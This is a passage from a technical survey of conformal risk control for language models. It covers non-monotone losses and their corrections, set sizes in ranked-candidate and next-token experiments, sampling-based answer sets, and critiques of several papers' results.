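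The probability in a tail guarantee differs from the δ of risk-controlling prediction sets. With α = 0.1, the tail guarantee allows one *document* in ten to have low recall, averaged over calibration sets, whereas δ = 0.1 allows one *calibration set* in ten to give a threshold whose risk is too high. Angelopoulos and colleagues cite an earlier method by Snell and others that combines the two by bounding a quantile of the loss with probability 1 − δ over calibration sets. They leave open whether the average loss over the worst few per cent of cases, another common tail measure, can be bounded without a δ.

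### Other monotone losses

An extraction system may need to meet several targets, for example an FNR of at most 0.05 for drug names and 0.2 for dates. If all the targets share a single λ, Angelopoulos and colleagues run the standard rule separately for each target and use the largest resulting threshold. Raising λ never increases any of the losses, so each expected loss stays within its own limit, with no correction for multiple testing however many targets there are. However, the target with the largest threshold then determines the size of every prediction set.

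The same reasoning applies to the worst loss over several small changes to the input. For example, one could compute the loss on each calibration question and on five paraphrases of it, then calibrate on the highest of the six. The maximum of monotone losses is monotone, so the expected worst-case loss on a new question and its paraphrases is at most α.

A loss can also give partial credit based on a hierarchy of labels rather than shared words. Angelopoulos and colleagues do this for images whose labels form a tree, in which a soup bowl is a kind of dish. Their loss is the number of steps between the returned labels and the nearest ancestor of the correct label, divided by the depth of the tree. This loss gives credit for a vague but correct answer. It requires an agreed hierarchy, such as the one for diagnosis codes, and most free text has none.

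### Losses that can rise when the set grows

All the losses so far ignore wrong members of the set or count only the best one, which is not enough for many applications. In extraction, every invented drug or diagnosis wastes someone's time and may do harm, so developers also care about precision or the F1 of the whole set, neither of which is monotone as the set grows.

Suppose the true items are A and B, and the model ranks three candidates in the order A, X, B. As λ grows, the candidates enter the set one at a time in that order.

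| Set | Precision | Recall | FNR | F1 of the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| A, X | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A, X, B | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 |

The FNR never rises. The whole-set F1 falls and then recovers, so its loss rises from 0.33 to 0.50 and then drops to 0.20. The precision-based loss goes from 0 to 0.50 to 0.33, which isn't monotone in either direction, so reversing the scale wouldn't help.

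In *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*, Shrestha and Kim (2026) aimed to keep the false discovery rate, the share of accepted entities that are wrong (one minus precision), to at most 10%. To meet this target on radiology reports, their method had to reject 59.3% of the extractions by GPT-4.1 but only 19.6% of those by Llama-4-Maverick. Both models had an entity F1 of 0.83 to 0.84 against physicians' annotations, so the difference in rejections more likely reflects how well each model's confidence separates right extractions from wrong ones than overall accuracy.

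### How the standard rule fails

The proof of conformal risk control relies on the loss being monotone, so that a larger λ is at least as safe. Without monotonicity, the rule can pick a setting that does well on the calibration set but not on new data. Angelopoulos and colleagues constructed a worst case of this failure, and *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) shows how the failure depends on the number of settings.

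There are m bad settings followed by one safe setting whose loss is always 0. At each bad setting, every example independently has a loss of 1 with probability p, which is above α, and a loss of 0 otherwise. The rule goes through the settings in order and stops at the first one whose calibration losses look low enough. Write q for the chance that a given bad setting passes by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − q)ᵐ, so the expected loss on a new example is

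p(1 − (1 − q)ᵐ).

When α = 0.3 and p = 0.5, a bad setting passes with 20 calibration examples if it has at most five losses of 1, which happens about 2.1% of the time. With ten bad settings the expected loss is 0.09, well below the target of 0.3, but with 100 it is 0.44. As m grows further, the expected loss approaches p, which can be arbitrarily close to 1. With 100 calibration examples instead of 20, the expected loss for 100 bad settings falls below 0.001, because a setting with a risk of 0.5 almost never has an average loss of 0.3 or less in a sample of that size.

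Aldirawi and colleagues show that in this example the rule controls the risk once n is large compared with log m/(p − α)². Because this depends on log m, squaring the number of settings only doubles the data needed. Settings with a risk only slightly above α are the hard cases, but choosing one by mistake does little harm.

The construction is also a much harder case than real data because it makes the losses at neighbouring values of λ independent. In real data, sets at neighbouring values share nearly all their members and so have similar losses, which gives the rule far fewer separate opportunities to select a value whose loss looks low only by chance.

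### Making the loss monotone

The oldest repair replaces the loss at λ with the highest loss at λ or any larger value:

L̃(λ) = max L(λ′) over all λ′ ≥ λ.

In the example with A, X and B, the whole-set F1 losses of 0.33, 0.50 and 0.20 become 0.50, 0.50 and 0.20. The new loss is monotone and never below the old one, so applying the standard rule to it controls the original risk exactly. This requires only exchangeability and an acceptable largest set.

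The repair can rule out sets that were acceptable under the original loss. With a tolerance of 0.4, it rules out the set containing only A and leaves only the full set. The problem is worse with longer lists. If two of 100 candidates are true, returning all of them gives a precision of 0.02 and a recall of 1, so F1 is 0.04 and the loss is 0.96. The repaired loss is then at least 0.96 at every smaller λ, so no setting can pass at any sensible α. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore recommend the method only for losses that are nearly monotone.

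A less strict version makes the average calibration loss monotone instead of each example's loss. It usually gives smaller sets, but Aldirawi and colleagues point out that its guarantee holds only in the limit of infinitely many calibration examples.

### Correcting for instability

Two papers from 2026 keep the loss unchanged and study how far the risk can then exceed α. Angelopoulos uses the stability argument from the proof section. In this argument, s is the average increase in an example's loss when the rule chooses λ without that example. If the rule's expected loss would be at most α − s given all n + 1 examples, then it is at most α given only n. In practice, the developer estimates s and runs the rule at α − s.

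The risk can exceed α by at most s, whose size depends on the assumptions. For an arbitrary loss between 0 and 1, Angelopoulos assumes independent draws, a finite grid of settings and a last setting whose loss is always 0. Then s is of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors. With 1,000 calibration examples and 100 settings, s is about 0.075, which is large if the target α is 0.1.

For smooth losses the excess is of order 1/n. Suppose each example's loss changes continuously, by at most K per unit of λ, and the average calibration loss crosses α with a slope of at least g. Then the excess is at most

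K / (g(n + 1)).

Removing one example moves the average loss by at most 1/(n + 1), which moves the crossing point by at most 1/(g(n + 1)). The loss can change at most K times as much as the crossing point does, so it changes by at most K/(g(n + 1)), or about 0.005 when K = 5, g = 1 and n = 1,000. The argument also requires the average loss to stay clearly above α everywhere before the crossing, because otherwise removing one example could make the rule jump to a distant setting.

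Angelopoulos tested the false discovery rate on outlines of polyps in images of the gut, with 500 calibration images. The estimate of s was 0.00007, and the results with and without the correction were almost identical. For a classifier that withholds its least certain predictions, where each example contributes an abrupt jump, the estimate was 0.006 with 1,000 images. Without the correction, accuracy on the predictions it issued was slightly below the 90% target.

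An outline contains thousands of pixels, so its loss is nearly continuous in λ. But adding or removing one name from a list of five makes precision jump, so the 1/n result doesn't strictly apply. Angelopoulos suggests that adding a little random noise to the threshold could smooth such losses. The estimates of s also come from the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the calibration set, and nobody has yet proved that this is valid here. A developer who uses these estimates therefore gives up the finite-sample guarantee, although the experiments suggest that this causes few problems.

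### Correcting for the number of settings

Aldirawi and colleagues derive a correction that needs no estimate. For m settings and a loss between 0 and 1, the standard rule has an expected loss of at most α + D, where

D = √(log(2m)/(2n)) + 1/(2√(2n log(2m))).

The first term dominates and is of order √(log m/n). It comes from applying Hoeffding's inequality to all m settings at once, which shows that any calibration average is unlikely to be far from the true risk. The theorem requires independent draws from one source, which is a stronger assumption than exchangeability. It also requires the true risk at the last setting to be at most α, which is weaker than the usual condition that every example's loss be at most α there.

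| Calibration examples | D with 100 settings | D with 200 settings |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.056 | 0.059 |
| 10,000 | 0.018 | 0.019 |
| 100,000 | 0.0056 | 0.0059 |

Running the rule at α − D brings the expected loss back to α, provided the last setting's risk is at most α − D. At α = 0.1 with 1,000 examples, the correction D is more than half of the permitted risk, and doubling the number of settings barely changes D.

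Aldirawi and colleagues also prove that the order √(log m/n) can't be improved for this rule. For any large enough n, some distribution meets all the conditions and makes the excess at least a constant times √(log m/n). A different rule might still do better. If the loss is smooth, the bound is of order √(log n/n) and doesn't depend on m. This is weaker than Angelopoulos's 1/n bound, but it doesn't require the average loss to cross α cleanly.

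They compared the repairs on photographs from MS-COCO, using a loss that combines the share of objects missed (weight 0.65) with a penalty for returning more than three detections (weight 0.35). The results below are over 3,000 random splits, with 2,500 calibration photographs, 200 settings and α = 0.33.

| Method | Average set size | Splits with test risk above α |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule, no correction | 5.1 | about 48% |
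| Standard rule at α − D | 8.7 | about 1% |
| Monotonised loss | 12.6 | about 2% |

A guarantee on average permits the 48%, even for a monotone loss like the FNR. The average risk of the uncorrected rule was close to 0.33, so non-monotonicity did little visible harm in this experiment. The corrected rule returned about 70% more detections, and its main benefit was protection against unlucky calibration sets. Learn then Test provides this protection explicitly, including for non-monotone losses.

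A more cautious rule does not necessarily produce larger sets. In a simulation by Aldirawi and colleagues where the safe last setting returned nothing, the corrected rule produced the smallest sets of the methods they compared.

The photograph experiment also shows that the condition on the last setting can be hard to meet. D is about 0.037 there, so the corrected rule ran at a level of about 0.29, but the measured risk at the last setting was higher, at about 0.32. Aldirawi and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established that the condition for the exact guarantee holds in this case.

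Whole-set F1 is harder to control because it has no safe extreme. Returning every candidate is safe for the FNR, and returning none is safe for the false discovery rate if an empty set counts as free of errors. But an empty set has an F1 of 0, and a set with every candidate has an F1 close to 0 when most candidates are wrong. A developer who wants to bound whole-set F1 has to add a safe last setting, such as passing the document to a person, and the guarantee becomes less useful the more often the rule chooses that setting. The developer can instead bound the FNR with the standard rule and measure precision on separate test data, but this gives no guarantee on precision.

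## Experiments on ranked candidates: how large the sets become

The theorems control the risk of a prediction set but not its size, which depends on the model and the data and has to be measured. Size is easiest to measure when a model scores every item on a finite list, such as candidate answers to a question or all the tokens in a vocabulary, and the threshold determines how many of the top-ranked items the set includes.

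### Twenty-five answers to one question

Angelopoulos and colleagues ran the first experiment on token-level F1, using Dense Passage Retrieval, a system from 2020, to answer questions from Natural Questions. Its retriever picks 100 Wikipedia passages that may contain the answer. A second model, the reader, extracts short spans from these passages and scores each as a possible answer. The several hundred best-scoring spans were the candidates. The loss was one minus the best token-level F1 in the set, with α = 0.3. Each of 1,000 random splits used 2,500 questions for calibration and the other 1,110 for testing.

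The measured risk averaged 0.2996, inside the theoretical range of 0.2992 to 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.0150 across splits.

Angelopoulos and colleagues plotted the set sizes but gave no numbers in the text. Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*, repeated the experiment with the same loss, α and number of questions. They found the same risk and an average set size of 24.6 answers. That average had a standard deviation of 1.83 across splits, which doesn't measure how much set size varies between questions. A variant that gives more weight to calibration questions resembling the new one produced sets averaging 23.0 answers.

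A list of 25 answers is much shorter than several hundred, but a reader still has to find the right one, and sometimes it isn't there. The spread of the risk allows a rough estimate of how often. When a fixed pool of questions is split at random, the gap between the average test loss and the average calibration loss has a standard deviation of

σ · √(1/2500 + 1/1110),

where σ is the standard deviation of the loss between questions. To get 0.0150, σ must be about 0.42. The highest possible value for a loss that averages 0.3 is 0.46, which occurs when every loss is 0 or 1. Most of the losses must therefore be close to 0 or 1. If every partial match had an F1 of 2/3, for example, partial matches would account for about one question in six. On nearly 60% of questions the set would contain a full match, and on about a quarter it would contain nothing that shares a word with a reference answer.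 Some of those apparent failures may be correct answers that the annotators didn't list.

A set of 25 candidates is of little use to someone who wants a quick answer. It could be more useful as an intermediate step, for example if another program checks each candidate against its source passage.

The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because its reader model predates today's generative models and can only copy spans from passages. The average of 24.6 reflects how well that model ranks its spans. Rescoring the same spans with a current model would probably allow a much shorter list.

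The paper's notation also contains a slip. It defines the set as all candidates y with f(X, y) ≥ λ, where f is the reader's score, so the set shrinks as λ grows, but the rule for choosing λ is written for a set that grows with λ. Taken literally, the rule would pick the lowest λ available, and the set would contain every candidate. The measured risk of 0.30 indicates that the experiment used the right direction, and replacing λ with −λ in the formula fixes the problem. Farinhas and colleagues print the same formula.

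### Sets of next tokens

A vocabulary is also a finite list, and a language model ranks all of it at every step. In the Kotla and Kotla experiment where sets averaged 847 tokens, Gemma-2B predicted the first token of the answer to a question about a given passage. Their score adds up the model's probabilities from the most likely token down to the true one. With 3,000 calibration examples and a 90% target, the threshold was 0.9847, so each set contains the top-ranked tokens that together hold about 98.5% of the probability. Coverage on 2,000 test examples was 91.2%. The median set had 612 tokens, because the model spreads its last few per cent of probability over hundreds of tokens.

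Kotla and Kotla then restricted the vocabulary to 55,721 of the model's 256,000 tokens. They removed 1,847 special tokens, such as padding and placeholders, and 198,432 tokens that never received a probability above 0.00001 in 1,000 validation examples. This reduced the mean set size to 142 tokens, with 90.8% coverage. When they also sharpened the probabilities, the mean fell to 4.3 tokens, with 89.7% coverage.

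Restricting the vocabulary can weaken the guarantee. If the true token is in the reduced vocabulary with probability p, coverage is at least (1 − α)p. Kotla and Kotla take p to be 1 because the reduced vocabulary contained the true token in all 1,000 validation examples. But they used the same examples to choose which tokens to keep. A true token usually gets a probability above 0.00001 in its own example, so this check was very unlikely to fail. The tokens at risk of being left out are rare names that didn't appear in those examples. WikiText-103, a second collection, provides better evidence because no true token there fell outside the reduced vocabulary.

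The assumption about p is also unnecessary, because a developer can give an infinite score to any calibration example whose true token is outside the reduced vocabulary. The ordinary theorem then guarantees the full 90%, as long as the developer chose the vocabulary using separate data. If too many true tokens are missing from the reduced vocabulary, the threshold becomes infinite and the system has to use the full vocabulary.

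The drop in set size is harder to explain. On average, 3,247 tokens per example had a probability above 0.00001, so a typical set of 612 consists almost entirely of such tokens. Removing tokens that never reach that level should therefore barely change the set. Removing the 1,847 special tokens could explain the drop only if about 500 of them ranked among the top 612 for a typical question, which seems unlikely.

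The sharpening, which Kotla and Kotla tuned on the calibration set, is no more reliable. Coverage fell to 72.3% at the sharpest setting, so the figure of 4.3 tokens deserves little weight. The figure of 847 comes from the plain procedure, whose coverage agrees with the theorem.

Many text generators use nucleus sampling, which draws the next token from the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose total probability exceeds a chosen value, often 0.9. If the model's probabilities were accurate, this set would contain the true next token about 90% of the time. *Conformal Nucleus Sampling* tests this on OPT, a family of models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, using 245,923 predictions from Wikipedia sentences. The models were overconfident, most of all on the predictions that seemed most certain, and the larger models were slightly more overconfident than the smaller ones.

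That paper's remedy is to sort predictions into ten groups by entropy (how spread out the probabilities are) and calibrate a threshold for each group. Neighbouring tokens in a sentence depend on each other, which violates exchangeability, but calibrating on one token per sentence gave similar results. The calibrated thresholds made little difference to the quality of the generated text.

*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Language Generation with Nearest Neighbors* compares the sizes of these sets with those from its own method, which stores the model's internal state at each calibration token. At each new step, the method finds the 100 most similar stored states and computes a threshold from their scores, giving closer states more weight. The target in the table is 90%, and set sizes are shares of the vocabulary.

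| Method | Open text: coverage | Open text: set size | German–English translation: coverage | German–English translation: set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus sampling | 89.1% | 5% | 83.4% | 38% |
| Conformal nucleus sampling | 99.1% | 90% | 99.9% | 99% |
| Nearest neighbours | 94.3% | 17% | 88.7% | 25% |

The open-text results are for an OPT model with 350 million parameters and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so even a set with 5% of the vocabulary contains about 2,500 tokens. That is too long a list for a person to use, but these sets serve as pools for sampling, where including many unlikely tokens matters less.

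Set sizes are only comparable at similar coverage. On open text, plain nucleus sampling had by far the smallest sets and almost reached the target coverage, but its coverage was less even across set sizes. Among predictions grouped by set size, the worst group had 71% coverage, compared with 80% for the nearest-neighbour method. In translation, the nearest-neighbour method had higher coverage and smaller sets than nucleus sampling, but it still missed the target, by as much as 7.5 percentage points with a smaller translation model.

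The 99% coverage of conformal nucleus sampling is suspiciously high, because coverage should be barely above 90% when the calibration and test data match. On open text, the thresholds came from Wikipedia and the test text from other websites, which may explain part of the excess.

### What determines the size

At a fixed risk level, set size depends mostly on how well the score ranks the candidates. Suppose two scoring methods rank the same candidates for nine calibration questions, and each prediction set contains the top k candidates, so k plays the role of λ. The invented numbers below are the correct answer's rank for each question under each method.

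| Question | Weaker ranking | Better ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 6 | 3 |
| 7 | 8 | 4 |
| 8 | 12 | 7 |
| 9 | 20 | 15 |

The loss is 1 if the set misses the correct answer and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.3, conformal risk control requires (misses + 1)/10 ≤ 0.3, which allows two misses. The weaker ranking needs k = 8 to cover seven of the nine questions, while the better one needs only k = 4 for the same guarantee.

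Question 7 determines the set size in both columns. If a scoring method ranked the correct answer first on questions 1 to 5 but matched the weaker ranking on the rest, its top answer would be right far more often, but it would still need sets of eight. A more accurate model therefore doesn't always give smaller sets, because set size depends on how far down the model ranks the correct answer on moderately hard questions.

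Real systems usually apply a threshold to the score instead of returning a fixed number of candidates, so that easy questions can have smaller sets than hard ones. The scores then also have to be comparable between questions. Sharpening a model's probabilities leaves the order of the tokens unchanged at each step but can change the average set size by changing which inputs get the large sets.

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Conformal Language Tasks with In-Context Ensembles*, provide evidence that ranking affects how much text is kept. Their system selects passages from a document, aiming to keep a chosen fraction of the relevant ones with high probability. They replaced a hand-written scoring prompt with the average of four scores, each from a language model given a different selection of labelled examples. At the same coverage, the system kept less text on all seven tasks,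 and about half as much in the best case. Calibration used only 100 labelled documents per task.

Averaging helps when the scorers underrate different relevant passages. Suppose a document has two relevant passages, one scorer gives them 0.9 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.2 and 0.8. To keep both passages, the cut-off can be no higher than 0.3 with the first scorer or 0.2 with the second. Both passages average 0.55, so the cut-off can rise to 0.55 and exclude more irrelevant text, as long as the irrelevant passages don't also score higher. If both scorers gave their lowest score to the same passage, averaging could not raise the cut-off above what the better scorer allows alone. Huang and colleagues also prove that the possible gain from each additional scorer shrinks roughly in proportion to the number already in use.

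Lowering the risk level α enlarges the sets most when α is already small. In the example with nine questions, lowering α from 0.3 to 0.2 allows only one miss, and the weaker ranking then needs 12 candidates instead of eight. At α = 0.1, no misses are allowed and it needs 20. Each time, the sets must cover a harder question, whose correct answer is further down the list. With real data, the few hardest questions may have no correct candidate, and then no threshold can meet a very low α.

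The choice of loss can also change the size of the set. Suppose that under the weaker ranking, an answer with an F1 of 2/3 appears at position 2 for question 6, position 3 for question 7 and position 5 for question 8. With the best-answer F1 loss, the top five candidates then give three losses of 1/3 and one loss of 1. The total of 2.0 just meets the limit for α = 0.3, so five candidates are enough instead of eight. The F1 loss never requires a larger set than the exact-match loss at the same α, because a set with an exact match has an F1 loss of 0. The guarantee is weaker, however, because partly correct answers also reduce the loss.

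Once the number of calibration examples n reaches a few hundred, adding more has little effect on the average set size, because the correction for finite data is already tiny. More examples mainly make the threshold less dependent on which ones the developer drew.

### Training a model to give smaller sets

Developers usually train a model first and calibrate it afterwards, so training ignores the threshold. In *Conformal Risk Training*, Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025) calibrate the model during training. They tested this on a model that outlines polyps in images of the gut. At each training step, they split a small batch of images in two, using one half to choose the threshold by conformal risk control and the other to measure the false positive rate (the share of healthy pixels that the model marks as polyp). They then adjusted the model to lower that rate.

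The difficulty is that the threshold changes with the model. For the FNR, the threshold equals the score of one pixel in the calibration half, so Yeh and colleagues can calculate how the threshold changes from how that pixel's score changes. After training, they calibrate again on fresh images, which preserves the guarantee.

The experiments compared this method with two others, which applied conformal risk control to the original model and to a model with ordinary additional training. All three kept the FNR at its target of 1%, 5% or 10%. The new method lowered the false positive rate by 23–42% on average. Without it, the rate reached 80% at the 1% target, an extreme example of how a small α can increase false positives. These results are from medical images, so they don't establish that the method would shrink sets of answers or extracted items by a similar amount.

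The closest counterpart with a language model is *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025), in which the model plans a robot's actions by choosing from a finite list at each step. If the prediction set contains one action, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person, so smaller sets mean fewer interruptions. Training adds a penalty when the set contains both the correct action and its strongest competitor. It adds no penalty when the correct action is missing, because the model should first learn to get the action right. In simulated tasks, this gave smaller sets and fewer requests for help than ordinary fine-tuning or an earlier method of conformal training.

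Wang and colleagues also avoid the problem that coverage at each step doesn't guarantee coverage of the whole sequence. They score each calibration plan by its worst step, the one where the model gives the correct action the lowest probability. The resulting threshold ensures that, with probability at least 1 − α, the sets contain the correct action at every step of a new plan. However, one difficult step in a plan can lower the probability cut-off for all the other steps, which makes their sets larger. The method controls coverage of a whole correct plan and gives no partial credit, unlike the FNR and F1.

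A similar effect appears when a model ranks whole answers. *LatentCP-DPO* (2026) compares several ways of training Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on human or automated preferences between answers. Each prompt comes with six ranked candidates, and every training method uses the same 1,500 prompts for calibration and 3,000 for testing. The paper's own method gave the smallest average set at 49 of the 50 coverage levels tested between 75% and 95%. But sets have little room to grow with six candidates per prompt, and the advantage may not carry over to lists of several hundred.

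## Experiments that sample answers from a language model

When a question has no list of candidate answers, the system has to generate them. The simplest way is to ask the model the same question k times and return all k answers. This wastes computation on easy questions, where later answers mostly repeat the first, and may stop too early on hard ones. Quach and colleagues vary the number of samples by question and calibrate the rule for when to stop.

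### Sample, reject, stop

Their procedure starts with an empty set and goes through the following steps at most 20 times.

1. Sample a new answer from the model.
2. Discard it if its quality score is below the quality threshold. The score is the model's probability for the answer, adjusted for length.
3. Discard it if its similarity to any answer already in the set is above the similarity threshold.
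4. Otherwise, add it to the set.
5. Compute a confidence score for the whole set, and stop if it reaches the stopping threshold.

The similarity measure is ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. It converts the length of that sequence into a score between 0 and 1, much as token-level F1 does with the number of shared words.

Quach and colleagues tried several confidence scores for the set. The baseline counts the samples, so every question gets the same number of samples. Another uses the highest quality score in the set, and a third adds up all the members' quality scores.

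Calibration is necessary because the probability that a sample is right is unknown and differs between questions. If every sample were independently right with a known probability of 0.3, six samples would all be wrong 11.8% of the time and seven would all be wrong 8.2% of the time, so seven would be enough for a risk of at most 0.1 without calibration.

One of their example sets is for a news article about boat debris that reached Oregon after the 2011 tsunami in Japan. The model drew 19 summaries and the procedure kept eight. Calibration had switched off the quality check for this task, so the procedure discarded the other 11 only because they were too similar to earlier ones. The set still includes both the first and sixteenth summaries, which report the same two facts in slightly different words, because ROUGE-L detects repeated wording better than repeated meaning.

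### Calibrating three thresholds together

Conformal risk control doesn't apply here because there are three thresholds and the loss isn't monotone in all of them. For example, lowering the quality threshold lets in poor answers whose scores count towards the sum, so the procedure may stop before it reaches a good answer. Quach and colleagues therefore use Learn then Test, which certifies threshold settings one by one.

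The loss is 1 if no answer in the set is admissible and 0 otherwise. With a yes-or-no loss, the number of failures among n independent calibration examples has a binomial distribution, which gives an exact p-value for each setting:

p = P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ number of failures).

The binomial p-value is the probability that a setting with a risk of exactly α would produce so few failures. For 20 failures in 100 examples and α = 0.3, it is 0.016. The Hoeffding p-value for the same average loss is 0.135, so the binomial test is much less conservative. In a single test at δ = 0.05, it accepts up to 22 failures in 100, compared with 17 for Hoeffding. Conformal risk control, which has a weaker guarantee, would accept up to 29.

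Just ten values for each of the three thresholds make 1,000 settings. Pareto testing splits the calibration data in two to avoid a heavy correction for testing so many. It uses the first part to find the settings that no other setting beats on both risk and efficiency, and orders them from most to least clearly safe. It then uses the second part for fixed-sequence testing in that order. Among the certified settings, Quach and colleagues choose the most efficient one, giving equal weight to a small set and a small share of samples drawn after the first admissible answer.

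The method guarantees with high probability that at least 1 − α of new questions get a set with an admissible answer. If no setting passes, it returns no thresholds.

### Turning overlap into a yes-or-no test

An admissible answer means something different in each of the three tasks.

| Task | Model that writes the answers | An answer is admissible if |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | LLaMA-13B, from 2023 | it exactly matches a reference answer, ignoring case, articles and punctuation |
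| News summaries (CNN/Daily Mail) | T5-XL, from 2020 | its ROUGE-L with a human summary is at least 0.35 |
| Chest X-ray reports (MIMIC-CXR) | an image encoder joined to GPT-2 small, from 2019 | it gets the same 14 clinical labels as the radiologist's report |

Applying a cut-off to a graded score discards information. Suppose the reference answer to a question is "Franklin Delano Roosevelt" and the model samples four answers in the order below. Each row gives the loss if the procedure stops after that answer.

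| Newest answer in the set | Its F1 | Best-answer F1 loss | Loss with a cut-off at F1 = 0.7 | Exact-match loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theodore Roosevelt | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1 | 1 |
| Roosevelt | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| Franklin Roosevelt | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 1 |
| Franklin Delano Roosevelt | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0 | 0 |

Exact match counts the third set as a complete failure, although almost any reader would accept "Franklin Roosevelt". The cut-off accepts it, so the fourth answer brings no further gain. The graded loss still gives extra credit for adding the missing middle name, but it also gives the wrong president a credit of 0.4. If every question went like this one and α were 0.5, the graded loss would let the procedure stop after two samples, and no set would contain an answer that makes clear which Roosevelt is meant. The cut-off would prevent this. For short answers, a well-placed cut-off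 mostly discards credit that means little.

How meaningful the guarantee is depends on the admission test. Quach and colleagues prove that a test stricter than the user's own standard is safe, because every answer that passes also meets the user's standard. Exact match is probably close to such a test, but the label test is not. It relies on CheXbert, a program that marks each of 14 conditions as positive, negative, uncertain or blank, without distinguishing left from right. In one example, a generated report passes although it places scarring in the wrong lung.

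ROUGE-L can accept a bad summary or reject a good one. In the boat example, the reference summary is mostly about a landfill and some Japanese fish. Quach and colleagues mark only the nineteenth summary as admissible, though it mentions neither, and fail the thirteenth, which mentions both. Counted by hand, ROUGE-L is about 0.35 for the thirteenth and 0.19 for the nineteenth, so the marks may be wrong, unless the test used another reference that the example leaves out.

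An admission test can also be too strict to use. Kladny, Schölkopf and Muehlebach (2024) repeated the X-ray task in *Conformal Generative Modeling with Improved Sample Efficiency through Sequential Greedy Filtering*, and only about 30% of the reports matched on all 14 labels. So they switched to an F1 score over the labels and accepted any report that scored above 0.6, a threshold they picked by hand.

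### What Quach and colleagues found

Each experiment consisted of 100 trials with δ = 0.05. Each trial used 10% of the examples to find and order the promising settings, 20% to test them and 70% to measure the results. For TriviaQA, these shares are about 1,470, 2,930 and 10,270 questions.

The average risk over trials was at or below the target at every level, and often close to it. On trivia questions, the sets were less than half as large as with the fixed-count baseline, whether the stopping rule used the highest quality score or the sum of the scores. This comparison averages over all values of α except those so high that one sample was enough or so low that even 20 were too few.

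The advantage in set size largely disappeared for summaries and X-ray reports, plausibly because the probability of a long text depends on many wording choices unrelated to whether it is correct. The highest-score rule still drew fewer unnecessary samples than the baseline on these tasks, which saves computation even if the final set is no smaller.

All three models are old, and LLaMA-13B answered from memory, with only 32 example questions in its prompt. A current model would get many more trivia questions right on the first attempt. A set of several answers would then be useful for a narrower range of α, and the average set would be smaller.

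### Scores for models that reveal no probabilities

Quach and colleagues' method needs the model's token probabilities, but some commercial models return only text. Later work therefore scores an answer by how often it appears among the model's sampled answers.

Most of these methods draw a fixed number of samples and calibrate a single threshold. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) shows how this fits split conformal prediction. Each calibration question gets the score of its best-scoring correct sample. A set contains a correct answer exactly when the threshold is loose enough to admit that sample, so the usual counting argument applies. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) proves that the guarantee still holds when the number of samples varies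 between questions, as long as the stopping rule depends only on the question and the samples.

The frequency of an answer among the samples is a rough substitute for its probability. Su, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *API Is Enough*, calculate that estimating one answer's probability to within a percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes 9,604 samples. Calibration needs only a good ranking, though, and a few dozen samples can provide that. But small samples produce ties. With ten samples, every answer that appears once has the same frequency, whether it is nearly correct or nonsense. To break ties, Su and colleagues give an answer a worse score if the samples for its question are scattered, and a better one if it resembles the most frequent answer.

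They give a calibration question an infinite score when no sample matches its reference, so the coverage guarantee applies to all questions, including those the model can't answer. The table compares their method with two others on TriviaQA, using the 2023 model Llama-2-13B.

| Target coverage | Su and colleagues: coverage | Su and colleagues: set size | Quach and colleagues: set size | Most frequent answers, fixed number: set size |
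|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80.1% | 2.19 | 2.29 | 2.70 |
| 75% | 75.3% | 1.43 | 1.55 | 1.90 |
| 70% | 70.3% | 1.08 | 1.28 | no valid set |
| 65% | 65.1% | 0.90 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

The sets here are slightly smaller even though this method does not use probabilities. On WebQuestions, a collection of search-engine questions, its sets were larger than those from the method of Quach and colleagues at 65% coverage, averaging 5.33 answers against 4.54, but smaller at 60% and below. An average below one, as in the last row, means that some questions get an empty set.

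*ConU* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2024) first groups the sampled answers by meaning. Half of an answer's score is the share of samples in its group, and the other half reflects how similar it is to the other groups, with larger groups counting more. An answer counts as correct if a sentence-comparison model rates its similarity to the reference at 0.7 or higher. The experiments used ten candidates per question and a target of 90% coverage.

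| Model | TriviaQA: coverage | TriviaQA: set size | MedQA: coverage | MedQA: set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 91.0% | 2.28 | 100.0% | 4.28 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 94.3% | 2.34 | 90.5% | 2.68 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 92.2% | 1.03 | 93.7% | 2.15 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 93.1% | 1.96 | 91.8% | 2.49 |

These numbers look much better than those of Su and colleagues, but the two guarantees are different. Wang and colleagues assume that at least one sampled answer is correct for every calibration and test question. Their 90% coverage therefore applies only to questions the model answers correctly at least once in ten attempts. With a weak model, this may exclude a large share of medical exam questions (MedQA).

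The 100% for LLaMA-2-7B probably comes from ties. If many correct answers appear only once in ten samples, a threshold that includes some of them includes nearly all of them, along with many wrong answers.

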